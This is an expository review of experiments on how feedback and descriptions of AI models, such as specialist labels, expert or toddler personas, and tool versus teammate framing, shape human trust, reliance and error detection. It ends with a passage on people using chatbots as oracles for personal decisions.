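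Agreement becomes misleading when the adviser shares the user's mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), 301 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to meet their dates again. Three versions of an AI model were each correct on 70% of the first 20 cases, but they agreed with the most common human prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. People got no feedback, and on later cases they relied more on the model that had agreed with them more, whether it was right or wrong. An assistant that repeats a popular misconception would therefore gain trust from the people who hold it.

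A little feedback can weaken this effect. When Lu and Yin told another group the model's overall accuracy after those 20 cases, that figure determined how much people relied on the model, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. Jaquiery and Yeung offered people a choice between an accurate adviser and one that tended to agree with them. Without feedback they split about evenly, but with it they chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time. People can use a single accuracy figure to decide how much to rely on a system overall, but not to identify the cases where they should rely on it.

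### Which everyday tasks supply feedback

Some work provides feedback almost at once. Code runs or fails, a spreadsheet formula returns an error, or a recipe turns out badly that evening. But this feedback may be partial, because a program can run and still give the wrong result. A programmer may therefore learn a lot about when the assistant's code crashes and very little about mistakes that don't cause an error.

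Other feedback comes late. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples, and much health advice is similar. The outcome also has many causes, so a person who doesn't get a job after an assistant has rewritten their application can't tell whether the rewriting was at fault. Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. Lu and Yin point out that a college never sees how a rejected applicant would have done. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never have a settled answer.

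The same assistant handles all of these tasks, so its users get feedback on some and not on others. If task A in the earlier two-task example were writing code and task B were career advice, a user could learn within weeks how good the assistant's code was but never discover how poor its career advice was. If they then trusted both equally and accepted everything, the harm from the bad career advice would equal the benefit from the good code.

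## Calling the assistant a specialist

Users who seldom find out whether an assistant's answers were right have to judge it partly by other information, such as its maker's description. Some makers now offer general assistants under specialist names. OpenAI, for example, has announced ChatGPT Health. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) mentions it as a sign that developers are building on people's habit of asking chatbots about their health.

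Describing an assistant as a specialist can involve two claims, that it is good at one kind of work and that people shouldn't depend on it for other kinds. The first may raise users' trust in it for that work. Only the second addresses when users shouldn't trust it, and researchers have tested that claim much less.

### What the two claims could be worth

In the earlier two-task example, the assistant is right 90% of the time on task A and 30% on task B, and the user working alone is right 60% of the time on both. Suppose the user can spot some mistakes, and on both tasks accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Now suppose the assistant's maker calls it a specialist in task A, and the user becomes less critical and accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

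| | Right overall before the label | Right overall if the label makes the user less critical |
|---|---|---|
| Task A (inside the field) | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| Task B (outside the field) | 48.6% | 33.6% |

On task A, the user now accepts nine wrong answers in every 100 instead of five. They still come out three points ahead, because they also reject fewer right ones. This assumes that a missed error does no more harm than a rejected right answer, which wouldn't be true of, say, drug doses. If they are just as relaxed on task B, they lose 15 points there. But if they take "not meant for that" as a reason to ignore the assistant on task B, they are right 60% of the time, over 11 points more than with no label.

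With these numbers, the label's effect matters several times as much outside the field as inside it, so an experiment that includes only questions inside the field would miss most of the effect.

### Television sets with a specialty

Research on specialist labels for machines goes back to an experiment with television sets by Nass, Reeves and Leshner, published in 1996 as *Technology and Roles*. It was part of a larger project in which Reeves and Nass argued that people respond to media much as they respond to other people. According to the Stanford University News Service, the social rule in this experiment was that people think more highly of specialists than of generalists.

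According to *The Media Equation*, Griffin's textbook chapter on the project, every participant watched one tape of news stories, on subjects such as business fraud and the closing of a military medical centre, and one tape of scenes from comedies such as *Cheers* and *Roseanne*. Half the participants watched both tapes on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The other half watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the comedies on another labelled "Entertainment Television".

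People who watched the specialist sets rated the news as more interesting, important, informative and disturbing. They also found the comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier, and thought the picture had better colour and clarity. Everyone watched the same tapes, so the labels must have caused the differences.

It's less clear why the labels worked. In *The Media Equation*, a review of Reeves and Nass's book of the same name, Dourish suspects that the result reflects American broadcasting more than how people treat technology. Viewers knew that some channels specialized in news, and may have assumed that the "News Television" was showing one of them. Reeves and Nass also considered this, and a second experiment they ran supported this explanation. They counted it as further evidence for their theory, with the network as the specialist. Dourish thinks the participants were just using what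 they knew about how news is made.

If Dourish is right, people reasonably treat a specialist label as evidence of where the content came from. The picture ratings are harder to explain this way, since a news channel has no obvious advantage in colour. They look more like the result of a general good impression that spread to qualities unrelated to the label. The same effect would be a problem for an AI assistant, because calling it a specialist in one field could also raise users' trust in it on tasks outside that field.

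In a later review, Nass and Moon call the television result a "premature cognitive commitment", meaning roughly that people accept information when they first meet it and don't reconsider it. A user who did this with an assistant's label would be slow to learn from the assistant's mistakes. The television experiment can't show whether this happens, because viewers rated programmes that contained no right or wrong answers. Neither Griffin nor Dourish describes anyone watching the news on the "Entertainment Television", which would have tested the "not meant for that" idea.

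### Specialist shopping agents

Later experiments applied the idea to online shops. In *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, Koh and Sundar (2010) had 140 people shop for wine online with help from either a specialist or a generalist web agent, a program that gives advice on the site. People with the specialist agent trusted the agent, the website and the product descriptions more than people with the generalist agent did.

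Koh and Sundar asked whether a specialist source leads people to rely on the rule of thumb that authorities can be believed, rather than examine the information themselves. People who check less would also see less evidence of the agent's mistakes. The higher trust is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because people could have examined the descriptions just as closely and still been more impressed.

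*Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents on e-commerce* (Koh and Sundar, 2010) reports another wine-shopping experiment, with 124 people, which separately varied whether the agent, the website and the computer were specialists. All three affected how much people trusted what they saw and how long they took to decide, and some of the effects depended on the combination. Decision time is at least a measure of behaviour, though a buyer may decide quickly without skipping any checks.

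Two studies of online shops with several product categories compared a single general adviser with a set of specialists, all of them animated characters. *Exploring the effects of specialist versus generalist embodied virtual agents* (Liew and Tan, 2018) found that 132 undergraduates rated the specialists as more expert and their information as more credible. They also trusted the website more and were more willing to buy, and the effects were stronger among women. *Designing Embodied Virtual Agents as Product Specialists in a Multi-Product Category E-Commerce* (Tan and Liew, 2020) found much the same with 122 people. Its specialists introduced themselves as specialists, and each handled one product category.

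In both studies, the shop with specialists also had more agents. Tan and Liew found that having several agents made the site feel more sociable, which raised trust in it. So part of the benefit came from the number of agents, and a company that gave its one assistant a specialist title shouldn't expect the full benefit.

These shopping experiments tested how customers respond to a specialist within its specialty. They measured trust and the intention to buy. The specialists discussed only their own products, so customers never had to decide whether to believe one about something else.

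### An AI nurse and ChatGPT

Landrum and colleagues brought the question to generative AI, in what they describe as one of the first preregistered experiments to compare a human professional, a specialized AI and a general chatbot. (Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.) In July 2025, 1,502 US adults read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Each participant saw the same adviser in all three:

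- Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse answering through a patient website
- an "AI nurse", which the researchers described as a custom-trained system that used medical data to simulate a health professional
- ChatGPT, which they described as a general-purpose AI that can give information on health but is "not purpose-built for clinical use"

The conversations were about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs to have children later. The researchers drafted all the conversations with ChatGPT, including the human nurse's, and then edited them.

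The table gives the average ratings. The advice ratings combine those from the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, while participants rated the adviser's competence after reading all three.

| Adviser | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient follow it? (1 to 4) | Competence of the adviser (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
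| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The human nurse did better than either AI on every measure. The AI nurse and ChatGPT didn't differ significantly on any of them, and the small differences all favoured ChatGPT. Each group had around 500 people, and judging by the study's margins of error, the specialist description could have raised average credibility by about 0.05 points at most. The human nurse's advantage over ChatGPT was 0.32 points.

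### Advice that sounds right

Half the participants read intuitive advice in the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, and half read accurate advice that went against common expectations. The unexpected advice on cholesterol was that full-fat dairy was acceptable for someone who ate fewer carbohydrates. The unexpected advice on chest pain was to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

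Participants gave the intuitive advice an average credibility rating of 3.46 and the counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than its source. This holds for whether participants thought the patient should follow the advice, but message and source had about the same effect on credibility. Whether the advice was intuitive still mattered far more than which of the two AI labels was used.

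Ordinary caution may explain part of the chest-discomfort result. A needless trip to the emergency room does much less harm than an untreated heart attack, so a careful person could prefer the intuitive advice without thinking the other advice was wrong. Landrum and colleagues instead suggest that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high.

Either way, participants seem to have judged the advice largely by whether it matched what they already believed, and the adviser's label didn't detectably change this. Whatever an assistant is called, people who judge its answers this way will tend to miss errors that sound sensible, and will also reject some good advice.

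### Why the specialist label had no average effect

Landrum and colleagues expected people to take the AI nurse's medical training as a sign of expertise. They offer three possible reasons why people didn't, and the older experiments help to judge these reasons.

One possible explanation is that each participant saw only one adviser and so couldn't compare. That can't be the whole explanation, because Koh and Sundar's second experiment also put each person in only one condition and still found effects. But seeing several advisers may still help. In the television experiment and the shops with animated advisers, people in the specialist condition met several specialists, which would have made the specialization hard to overlook.

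Another possible reason is that ChatGPT is famous and the AI nurse was new to everyone. ChatGPT's reputation could have made up for its lack of a medical title. The comparison was therefore probably between a medical title and a well-known brand, and an unnamed general assistant would have made a cleaner control.

Finally, people may already think that general AI systems are competent at health questions. This fits the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, in which participants tended to credit an AI with one general ability. People who believe this have little reason to expect a medical AI to be much better at health questions than a general one. Landrum and colleagues add that the words "not purpose-built" may have been too mild to lower trust when nothing was said about possible errors.

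Inattention is a less likely explanation. The researchers immediately removed anyone who couldn't identify whose advice they were reading, so the remaining participants had at least noticed the name. They may still have skimmed the description of how the AI nurse was trained.

The AI nurse's label also combined a field with a profession. "Nurse" may have led people to compare the machine with real nurses and judge it worse, while ChatGPT wasn't presented as a member of any profession. The experiment doesn't show whether a plainer name, such as "medical assistant software", would have done better or worse.

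### People who are sceptical of medicine

Participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, with a correlation of 0.18. The researchers measured this medical scepticism by agreement with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Scepticism did not correlate significantly with the rated competence of ChatGPT or the human nurse, although sceptical participants did find the human nurse less trustworthy.

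The study's regression results imply that a person one standard deviation more sceptical than average would rate the AI nurse about a quarter of a point above ChatGPT on the seven-point competence scale. A person one standard deviation less sceptical than average would rate ChatGPT about a third of a point above the AI nurse. The specialist label therefore seems to have raised ratings among more sceptical people and lowered them among less sceptical people, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

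Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it combined medical knowledge with independence from the medical establishment, whereas ChatGPT offered only the independence. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and the correlation is small, so the pattern needs confirming.

Landrum and colleagues cite earlier research that links medical scepticism to having no regular doctor and putting off visits. So if a medical label does raise sceptics' trust in an assistant, it would do so among the people least likely to hear from a clinician that the assistant had got something wrong.

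The experiment measured only trust. Participants read and rated someone else's conversation, so they didn't have to rely on the advice, and none of it was clearly wrong. They had no chance to learn where the AI nurse or ChatGPT was weak. A label that doesn't change first impressions could still affect how people react to a mistake. For instance, they might be less forgiving when a medical AI makes a medical error, or more inclined to blame the question rather than the AI.

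### One adviser or a team of experts

Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues (2018) came closer to real use in *Different but Equal*. They built a Portuguese-language chat system for Brazilian bank customers who knew little about finance and wanted to invest small sums. Three of its four chatbots were experts, one each on savings accounts, treasury bonds and bank certificates of deposit. The fourth was a general adviser that led the conversation and summed up.

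A user who wanted to invest 5,000 reais for two years would get an estimate from each expert, and the general adviser would point out which investments paid more. For the single-assistant version, the researchers changed the interface so that every message appeared to come from the same chatbot. The two versions gave identical answers. This avoids one problem with comparing real products, where a specialist may also be better or worse than the general assistant.

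In two studies, people reached their goals equally well with either version. Pinhanez and colleagues found signs that people could predict the chatbots' behaviour better when there was a team, with no extra effort to keep track of the conversation. They had expected the team to be harder work, as meetings with several people often are, and some earlier research had found that multiple chatbots confused users more.

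Of these results, only this one concerns something like learning. A user who sees the bond expert answer every question about bonds can predict who will speak next and on what topic. But predicting this is different from knowing when the bond expert will be wrong, and the team and the single adviser made exactly the same mistakes.

The system also let an expert reply only when a user addressed it or asked about its product, and the researchers had programmed it to recognize questions on that topic. Because the software enforced this limit, users didn't have to remember it. An assistant built on a general language model may answer a question outside its stated field as fluently as one inside it, and then the user has to notice that the label no longer applies.

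### Questions outside the stated field

The AI nurse experiment comes closest to testing the description "not meant for that". Participants read that ChatGPT wasn't built for clinical use, then saw it give clinical advice, and found the advice about as credible as the AI nurse's. This is some evidence that a mild disclaimer does little, but not strong evidence, because no group saw ChatGPT without the disclaimer, and such a group might have trusted it more.

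A proper test would give everyone the same answers, some of them wrong, to questions inside and outside a field such as health. One group would read only that the assistant is good at health questions, another only that it isn't meant for questions outside health, a third both statements, and a fourth neither. The researchers would count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted in each field. If "good at health" also made people accept more wrong answers about tax, the label would cause the same kind of harm as in the two-task example. Repeating the questions with feedback would show whether people who had read about the limits found the assistant's weak spots sooner.

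The result would also depend on whether the label was accurate. Landrum and colleagues point out that a medical assistant and a general chatbot may rely on similar underlying technology, so the medical assistant won't necessarily perform worse outside medicine. Suppose a health assistant is right 75% of the time on both health and tax questions, and a user alone is right 60% of the time on tax. If the user doesn't ask it about tax because it is "not meant for that", their accuracy on tax questions will be 15 percentage points lower than if they had relied on it. The same user could still accept wrong answers about health, since they can't tell from the label which health questions the assistant gets wrong.

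## Describing the assistant as an expert, a novice, a tool or a partner

A company can also describe how capable its assistant is, or its role in the user's work, without naming a field, for example by calling it an expert or a beginner, a tool or a teammate. Experiments on these descriptions mostly measure what people think of the assistant afterwards. A few measure reliance or how many errors people catch, and hardly any test whether people learn where the assistant fails.

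### A travel bot modelled after a toddler

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a holiday with a chatbot. Participants compared trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin and Paris, then chose a hotel and two flights. Before they began, most read that the bot was "modeled after" one of four characters, while a control group read no comparison. The researchers chose the characters using other people's ratings of how warm and competent a bot modeled after each one would be.

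| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Low warmth | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |
| High warmth | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |

Five customer-support workers, rather than an AI, typed the bot's replies. They used a database of hotels and flights and didn't know which description a participant had read. If a participant asked about anything outside the database, the workers replied that they didn't have that information. The results cover 140 people, after the researchers removed 13 who suspected they were talking to a person.

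When the description led people to expect more of the bot, they rated it lower after using it. All ratings below are out of five.

| | Low-competence characters | High-competence characters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The control group's expectations scored 2.99, close to those of the high-competence groups, so people seem to start with fairly high expectations of a chatbot even when nobody has praised it.

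However, people have to try an assistant before it can surprise them. In a separate study, 80 new participants read about one of the four characters without trying the bot. They rated their interest in trying it and using it long-term at 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.50 for the others. Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, attracting users with a competent character and lowering their expectations once the conversation starts, for instance by having the bot mention that it is still learning.

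Another study by Khadpe and colleagues, with about 20 people per description, added a middle schooler, a young student and a recent graduate. Intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. The researchers describe a steady decline as competence rises, but the only statistically significant differences involved the toddler. The middle schooler scored lowest on willingness to cooperate, although people had judged it less competent than every character except the toddler.

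Some of the effect may therefore come from the toddler description in particular, not from low competence in general. A travel agent modelled after a toddler is an odd and funny idea, and people may have been generous to it for that reason. The averages in the first study don't rule this out, because they combine the results for the toddler and the teenager.

### Expectation violation

Khadpe and colleagues wanted to decide between two theories of how expectations affect ratings. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so high expectations lead to high ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they expected. This departure is called an expectation violation, and it can be a pleasant surprise or a disappointment. A simple version of contrast theory is

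rating = experience + *k* × (experience − expectation)

where *k* is greater than zero. In the first study, the two groups' expectations differed by 0.69 points and their later usability ratings by 0.44 points in the opposite direction, which makes *k* about 0.64. The experience itself then works out at about 3.4, which is higher than either group expected. (This treats the ratings before and after use as points on one scale.)

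Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent bot makes mistakes. But people who had read about a competent character rated the bot's usability higher after using it (3.58) than before (3.10). On average, the bot exceeded their expectations, though by less than it did for people given a modest description. The experiment is therefore better evidence that modest descriptions help than that ambitious ones lead to disappointment. The bot worked at a human level throughout, and a worse one might have disappointed the people who expected a professional.

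The results for warmth fit assimilation theory better. People were more willing to cooperate with the warm characters, wrote about 101 words to them compared with 82 to the others, and spent around four minutes longer talking to them. Some used the extra time to ask about luggage or hotel amenities, and so learned more about what the bot could do.

All of these ratings measure how satisfied people were, not how reliable they thought the bot was. In the earlier calculation, a user who started out believing the assistant was more reliable also ended up believing so, but the usability ratings went the opposite way. A user could be delighted with an assistant that beat low expectations without learning more about when it will fail. The travel bot had a clear limit, its database, but Khadpe and colleagues didn't ask people to predict which questions it couldn't answer.

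*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, gives examples of real disappointment. In it, 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For one group, a panel showed the bot's "thinking" for five seconds before each reply, with text about expert guidance and evidence. Another group saw thinking that stressed empathy, and a third saw none. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the displayed text in response to a separate instruction to describe the bot's values, so the text wasn't a record of how the bot had reached its answer. The instruction for generating the advice was the same in every group.

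People who saw the expert thinking rated the bot 71.6 out of 100 on a scale of understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no thinking. Only one of the scale's four items is directly about trust. People who saw empathetic thinking gave a rating of 65.4, so part of the gain may have come from seeing any thinking at all. Ratings of competence didn't differ significantly.

In their comments, some participants said they expected solid, dependable guidance from the expert bot. Others were disappointed, including one who wrote that the thinking "set a higher expectation for the quality of advice" than the basic reply could meet. Cox and colleagues don't count how many people felt this way, and disappointment with thin advice differs from noticing wrong advice. Still, the comments describe a kind of disappointment that the average ratings in the travel study don't show.

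### When users can't tell how good the advice is

People can compare an assistant's performance with what its description led them to expect only once they have some experience with it. Without that experience, they have little besides the description to judge it by, and a claim of expertise tends to make them rely on the assistant more.

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, asked people questions with answers between 0 and 100, such as how many of the shapes in a picture were green triangles. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion and then answered again. The suggestion was always between six and nine points from the participant's own first answer, whoever it supposedly came from. The researchers measured its influence by how far people moved towards it:

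influence = change in the answer ÷ distance from the first answer to the suggestion

In the first experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, suggestions came either from an AI system with an impressive name or from another online worker, both described as having outscored most people in an earlier experiment. The AI's influence was 57% and the worker's was 45%. The second experiment, with 36 people, changed only the descriptions. The human adviser was described as a group of experts with years of experience, and the machine as an algorithm that pooled several online workers' answers. The experts' influence was 58% and the algorithm's was 45%.

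Hou and Jung think this explains a long disagreement over whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from people. Many studies that found a preference for people compared an algorithm with a physician or another expert, while those that found a preference for algorithms often used ordinary participants as the human advisers.

Their third experiment, with 129 people, compared six descriptions more directly.

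| Description of the adviser | Influence |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 69% |
| AI that outscored most earlier participants | 61% |
| Computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 56% |
| Algorithm that pooled online workers' answers | 51% |
| Person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 44% |
| Online worker who outscored most earlier participants | 41% |

The differences among the three machines could be due to chance. The description clearly mattered for human advisers, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that calling an algorithm more or less expert changes how much people rely on it. A ten-point gap between the AI and the algorithm would matter if it were real, but the groups were too small to establish that. Perceived expertise helped explain why some advisers had more influence than others. The researchers kept data from only about a third of the people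 they recruited, mostly because the others failed attention checks or moved the answer slider in ways that suggested carelessness.

Participants never found out whether a suggestion was right, so the experiments measured reliance but couldn't test learning. This may also explain why the results seem to conflict with the travel study, where an impressive description lowered ratings. In that study, people had used the service and could see that it worked.

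### Descriptions that people don't accept

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), people who read a discouraging description of an AI mostly still expected it to help them. Participants had to decide which of two similar letters, such as E and F, had flashed on a screen. Of the 64 people in the main analysis, 31 read that an AI would adjust the pace of the task to their stress level and had improved earlier users' performance. The other 33 read that the system was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and raised stress. Neither group had any AI, and the researchers just labelled half of the trials "active" and half "inactive".

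Across both groups, and combining estimates from before and after the task, people put their score at about 142 letters out of 200 with the AI supposedly active and 130 with it inactive. The description had no clear effect on these estimates. People's real accuracy was 90.1% with the AI supposedly active and 89.4% without it, a difference of between one and two letters in 200. This small improvement is a placebo effect, but people imagined a benefit of nearly 13 letters. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) had already reported that people rated their performance higher when they believed an AI was adapting word puzzles to them, although their error rate didn't change.

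This is some evidence about learning as well as expectations, because after hundreds of trials people still believed in a benefit that was almost entirely imaginary. However, only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they fully believed in the AI, and the task gave them no easy way to count their own mistakes.

The negative description may also have failed partly because people didn't take it in. Kloft and colleagues gave it to another 90 people online and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who could continue without passing expected the AI to help them get about 20 more letters right out of 200, while those who had to pass expected a gain of only three, which was indistinguishable from none. But even the group that had to pass expected to be faster with the AI and to do better overall. Users who understand a warning seem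 to lower their expectations, though not as much as its wording would justify.

People also resist believing that an AI has bad motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. One group read that it cared about them, another that it had no motives, and the third that it was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group and 79% of the second came to see the chatbot as described, but only 44% of the third did. Those who read that it cared also rated it more effective at giving mental-health advice.

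The chatbots were identical at the start, but people who thought the AI was caring wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively. The difference grew as the conversations went on. The pattern was reversed for people who thought the AI was manipulative. The effects were stronger with GPT-3, an early large language model, than with ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

A description can therefore interfere with learning by changing the answers a user receives, which the earlier calculation left out. Someone who expects a kind assistant and writes to it kindly will collect evidence that it is kind. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured tone, not accuracy. If users also gave more detail to an assistant they thought of as a capable partner, it might give them better answers, which would make the description partly true.

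### Tool or teammate

Some employers now describe AI systems as members of staff. Wiles, Kropp and their colleagues tested how this affects error detection, which is closer than a trust rating to learning where an assistant fails. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they gave 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance five documents that contained errors. Some participants read that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, some that a human team member called Alex had, and the rest that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. They had 20 minutes to review as many documents as they could. The magazine Success reports that the researchers counted 813 of the responses as reliable.

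The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that calling the AI an employee instead of a tool generally made little difference to how closely managers checked the documents. The exception was the roughly 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts. Among them, the employee label reduced error detection by about 16%, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. They also relied more on other people to catch errors they had missed.

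Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, give a slightly different figure of 18% fewer errors found. They also report that managers' sense of personal accountability for errors fell by nine percentage points, while the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by eight. Wiles explains this by analogy. People who make a mistake with a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they started calling it Steve, they might come to think Steve had made the mistake.

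The difference in error detection across the whole sample was small, so the drop in this subgroup doesn't show the effect on managers in general. If the same 23% applies to the reliable responses, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each label. Their employers may also differ from others in many ways, so it isn't clear that the organisational charts themselves made these managers sensitive to the label. The result is still a reason for caution, since these are the workplaces where people would hear an AI described as a colleague.

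A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap had a more favourable result for describing the assistant as a partner. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, trained some employees to treat Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a "thought partner". The training compared it to a smart intern and had people practise refining its work through several rounds of prompts. The other employees learned Copilot's features and basic prompting, as they would with any software tool. Everyone then wrote a plan for answering concerns about AI, such as data privacy and job losses. The partnership training was associated with better documents only at the top of the quality range.

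The 388 participants came from a single company, and only 210 of the documents from this task entered the analysis. All the partnership training was in the afternoon and all the standard training was in the morning, so the time of day could explain some of the difference. The partnership group had also just done a different version of an earlier task. An AI model graded the documents, and its grades were sensitive to length. Even without these problems, the experiment would show the effect of training and practice more than the effect of a label. It also measured the quality of the finished work, not whether people noticed Copilot's mistakes.

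A partner label could also make people more willing to correct an AI by making it seem more like a colleague, if they check human work more carefully than AI work. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it than when they believed a person had. But the managers checked the work of Alex, Alex-3 and the unnamed tool about equally closely overall, which doesn't support the idea that the label has this effect.

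### The case for a specialised collaborator

A company could combine two kinds of description and introduce its assistant as, for example, a tax specialist that works through a tax return with the user. The argument that this would help people learn where the assistant fails has three premises:

1. The description narrows what users expect the assistant to do well.
2. Narrower expectations make its failures easier to interpret.
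3. Partnership invites users to check its work.

There is good evidence that a description can change expectations, since a single line about a toddler or a professional did so in the travel study. Khadpe and colleagues also argue that people would expect an "administrative assistant" to know their calendar but not recipes, which would mean that a description can narrow expectations to certain tasks. But they measured expectations for only one kind of task, so their results show that descriptions can raise or lower expectations, not that the effect differs by task. The best objection is that people may treat any description as a judgment of the assistant's general ability. Participants in the AI nurse experiment found the nurse no more credible on health than ChatGPT, and those who read Kloft and colleagues' warning still expected the AI to help. A name alone is probably not enough to narrow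 expectations, and users may have to show that they have understood the assistant's limits.

If expectations do narrow, failures should become easier to interpret. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be right 90% of the time on every subject or right 30% of the time on every subject. This user expects it to get 60% of tax questions right. After one wrong answer about health, that expectation falls to 38%, because the mistake makes it more likely that the assistant is poor at everything.

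Another user has read that the assistant is a tax specialist. This user thinks the description is equally likely to be accurate (90% right on tax and 30% on health) or only marketing (60% right on both), and so expects the assistant to be right on 75% of tax questions. The same wrong answer about health makes the description more believable and raises the expectation for tax to 79%. The user treats the mistake as a sign that the assistant is weak on health and keeps relying on it for tax. Lopez and colleagues' smart-home experiment is consistent with this, since having separate assistants kept a fault in one room from lowering trust in the others.

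But this reasoning depends on the description being roughly right. If the assistant gets a tax question wrong, the second user's expectation for health rises from 45% to 54%, because the mistake suggests that the description was marketing and that the assistant is about equally capable in both subjects. This inference is wrong if the assistant is poor at both, a possibility this user never considered. Users who believe the stated limits may also never discover that the assistant is good at other subjects.

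The premise about checking has the most mixed evidence. People talked longer with the warm travel bots and asked more questions, and the partnership training at Gap taught employees to refine the assistant's work instead of taking the first draft. But asking more questions isn't the same as checking, and warmth can also make people more accepting. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, one participant who saw the empathetic thinking was willing to accept the suggestion because of that empathy.

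A stronger objection is that people share responsibility with a partner. The managers who were used to AI on the organisational chart found fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee, and passed more of the checking to others. However, HCAMag reports that the researchers presented Alex-3 as a direct report, not as a partner whose work the user shares. People may assume that an employee has already checked its own work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether AI counts as a teammate, and that calling it one doesn't mean the person and the AI will perform well together. Workers may see the same monitoring by an AI as useful support or unwelcome supervision.

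Telling users what to check might keep the benefit of describing the assistant as a partner while avoiding some of the confusion about who is responsible. For example, the assistant could be introduced as a partner that drafts the tax return while the user checks every figure against the original documents. Any improvement might come from the instruction alone, so an experiment would have to give the same instruction to people who had read that the assistant was a tool.

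### Descriptions combined with repeated feedback

The experiments on feedback showed that even a user who interprets failures well and checks often can learn only if checking shows whether the answers were right. A direct test of the argument would therefore give people the same assistant under different descriptions, let them see over many rounds where it succeeds and fails, and then ask them to predict its errors or decide when to use it. No published experiment appears to have done this with an assistant described as a specialised collaborator.

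A master's thesis by de Jong (2020), *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion*, examines whether the way an algorithm is represented changes people's trust in it. Participants make a series of estimates with the algorithm's answers as suggestions. But trusting an algorithm on estimation tasks is different from knowing which tasks it is bad at.

Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with two sets of mathematics problems is the closest test of learning. Even after repeated feedback, people who saw the AI as the human-like "Morgan" were more likely to give it everything than people who saw it as a black box. They were also less likely to find the best arrangement, but only in one of the two samples, so the evidence is thin. Still, it suggests a risk in the word "collaborator". If the word makes an assistant seem like a person, users may expect it to have a person's strengths and weaknesses, and be slower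 to learn where it differs. A description that names the assistant's field and the user's part in the work, without giving the assistant a human name or manner, would avoid some of that risk.

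## Treating the assistant as an oracle

Users have to decide how much authority to give an assistant even when nobody has described it as an expert, a tool or a partner. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask language models to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or what a friend's message means. They call this using the model as an oracle. The ancient Greeks took such questions to the oracle at Delphi, but the journey was long and the answer often ambiguous, so they still had to work out what it meant for them. A chatbot, by contrast, replies at once, in detail and usually with confidence.

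Studies of this kind of use, and of similar deference on factual questions, mostly measure reliance and sometimes trust. Few test whether people learn where an assistant fails.

### Asking for a verdict or for help reaching one

Cheng and colleagues sort personal requests into four tasks, two about the user's beliefs and two about the user's actions. In each task the user can ask the AI for a judgement, which is an oracle request, or for help forming one.

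| Task | Oracle role and example | Alternative role and example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualiser: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
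| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist: "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
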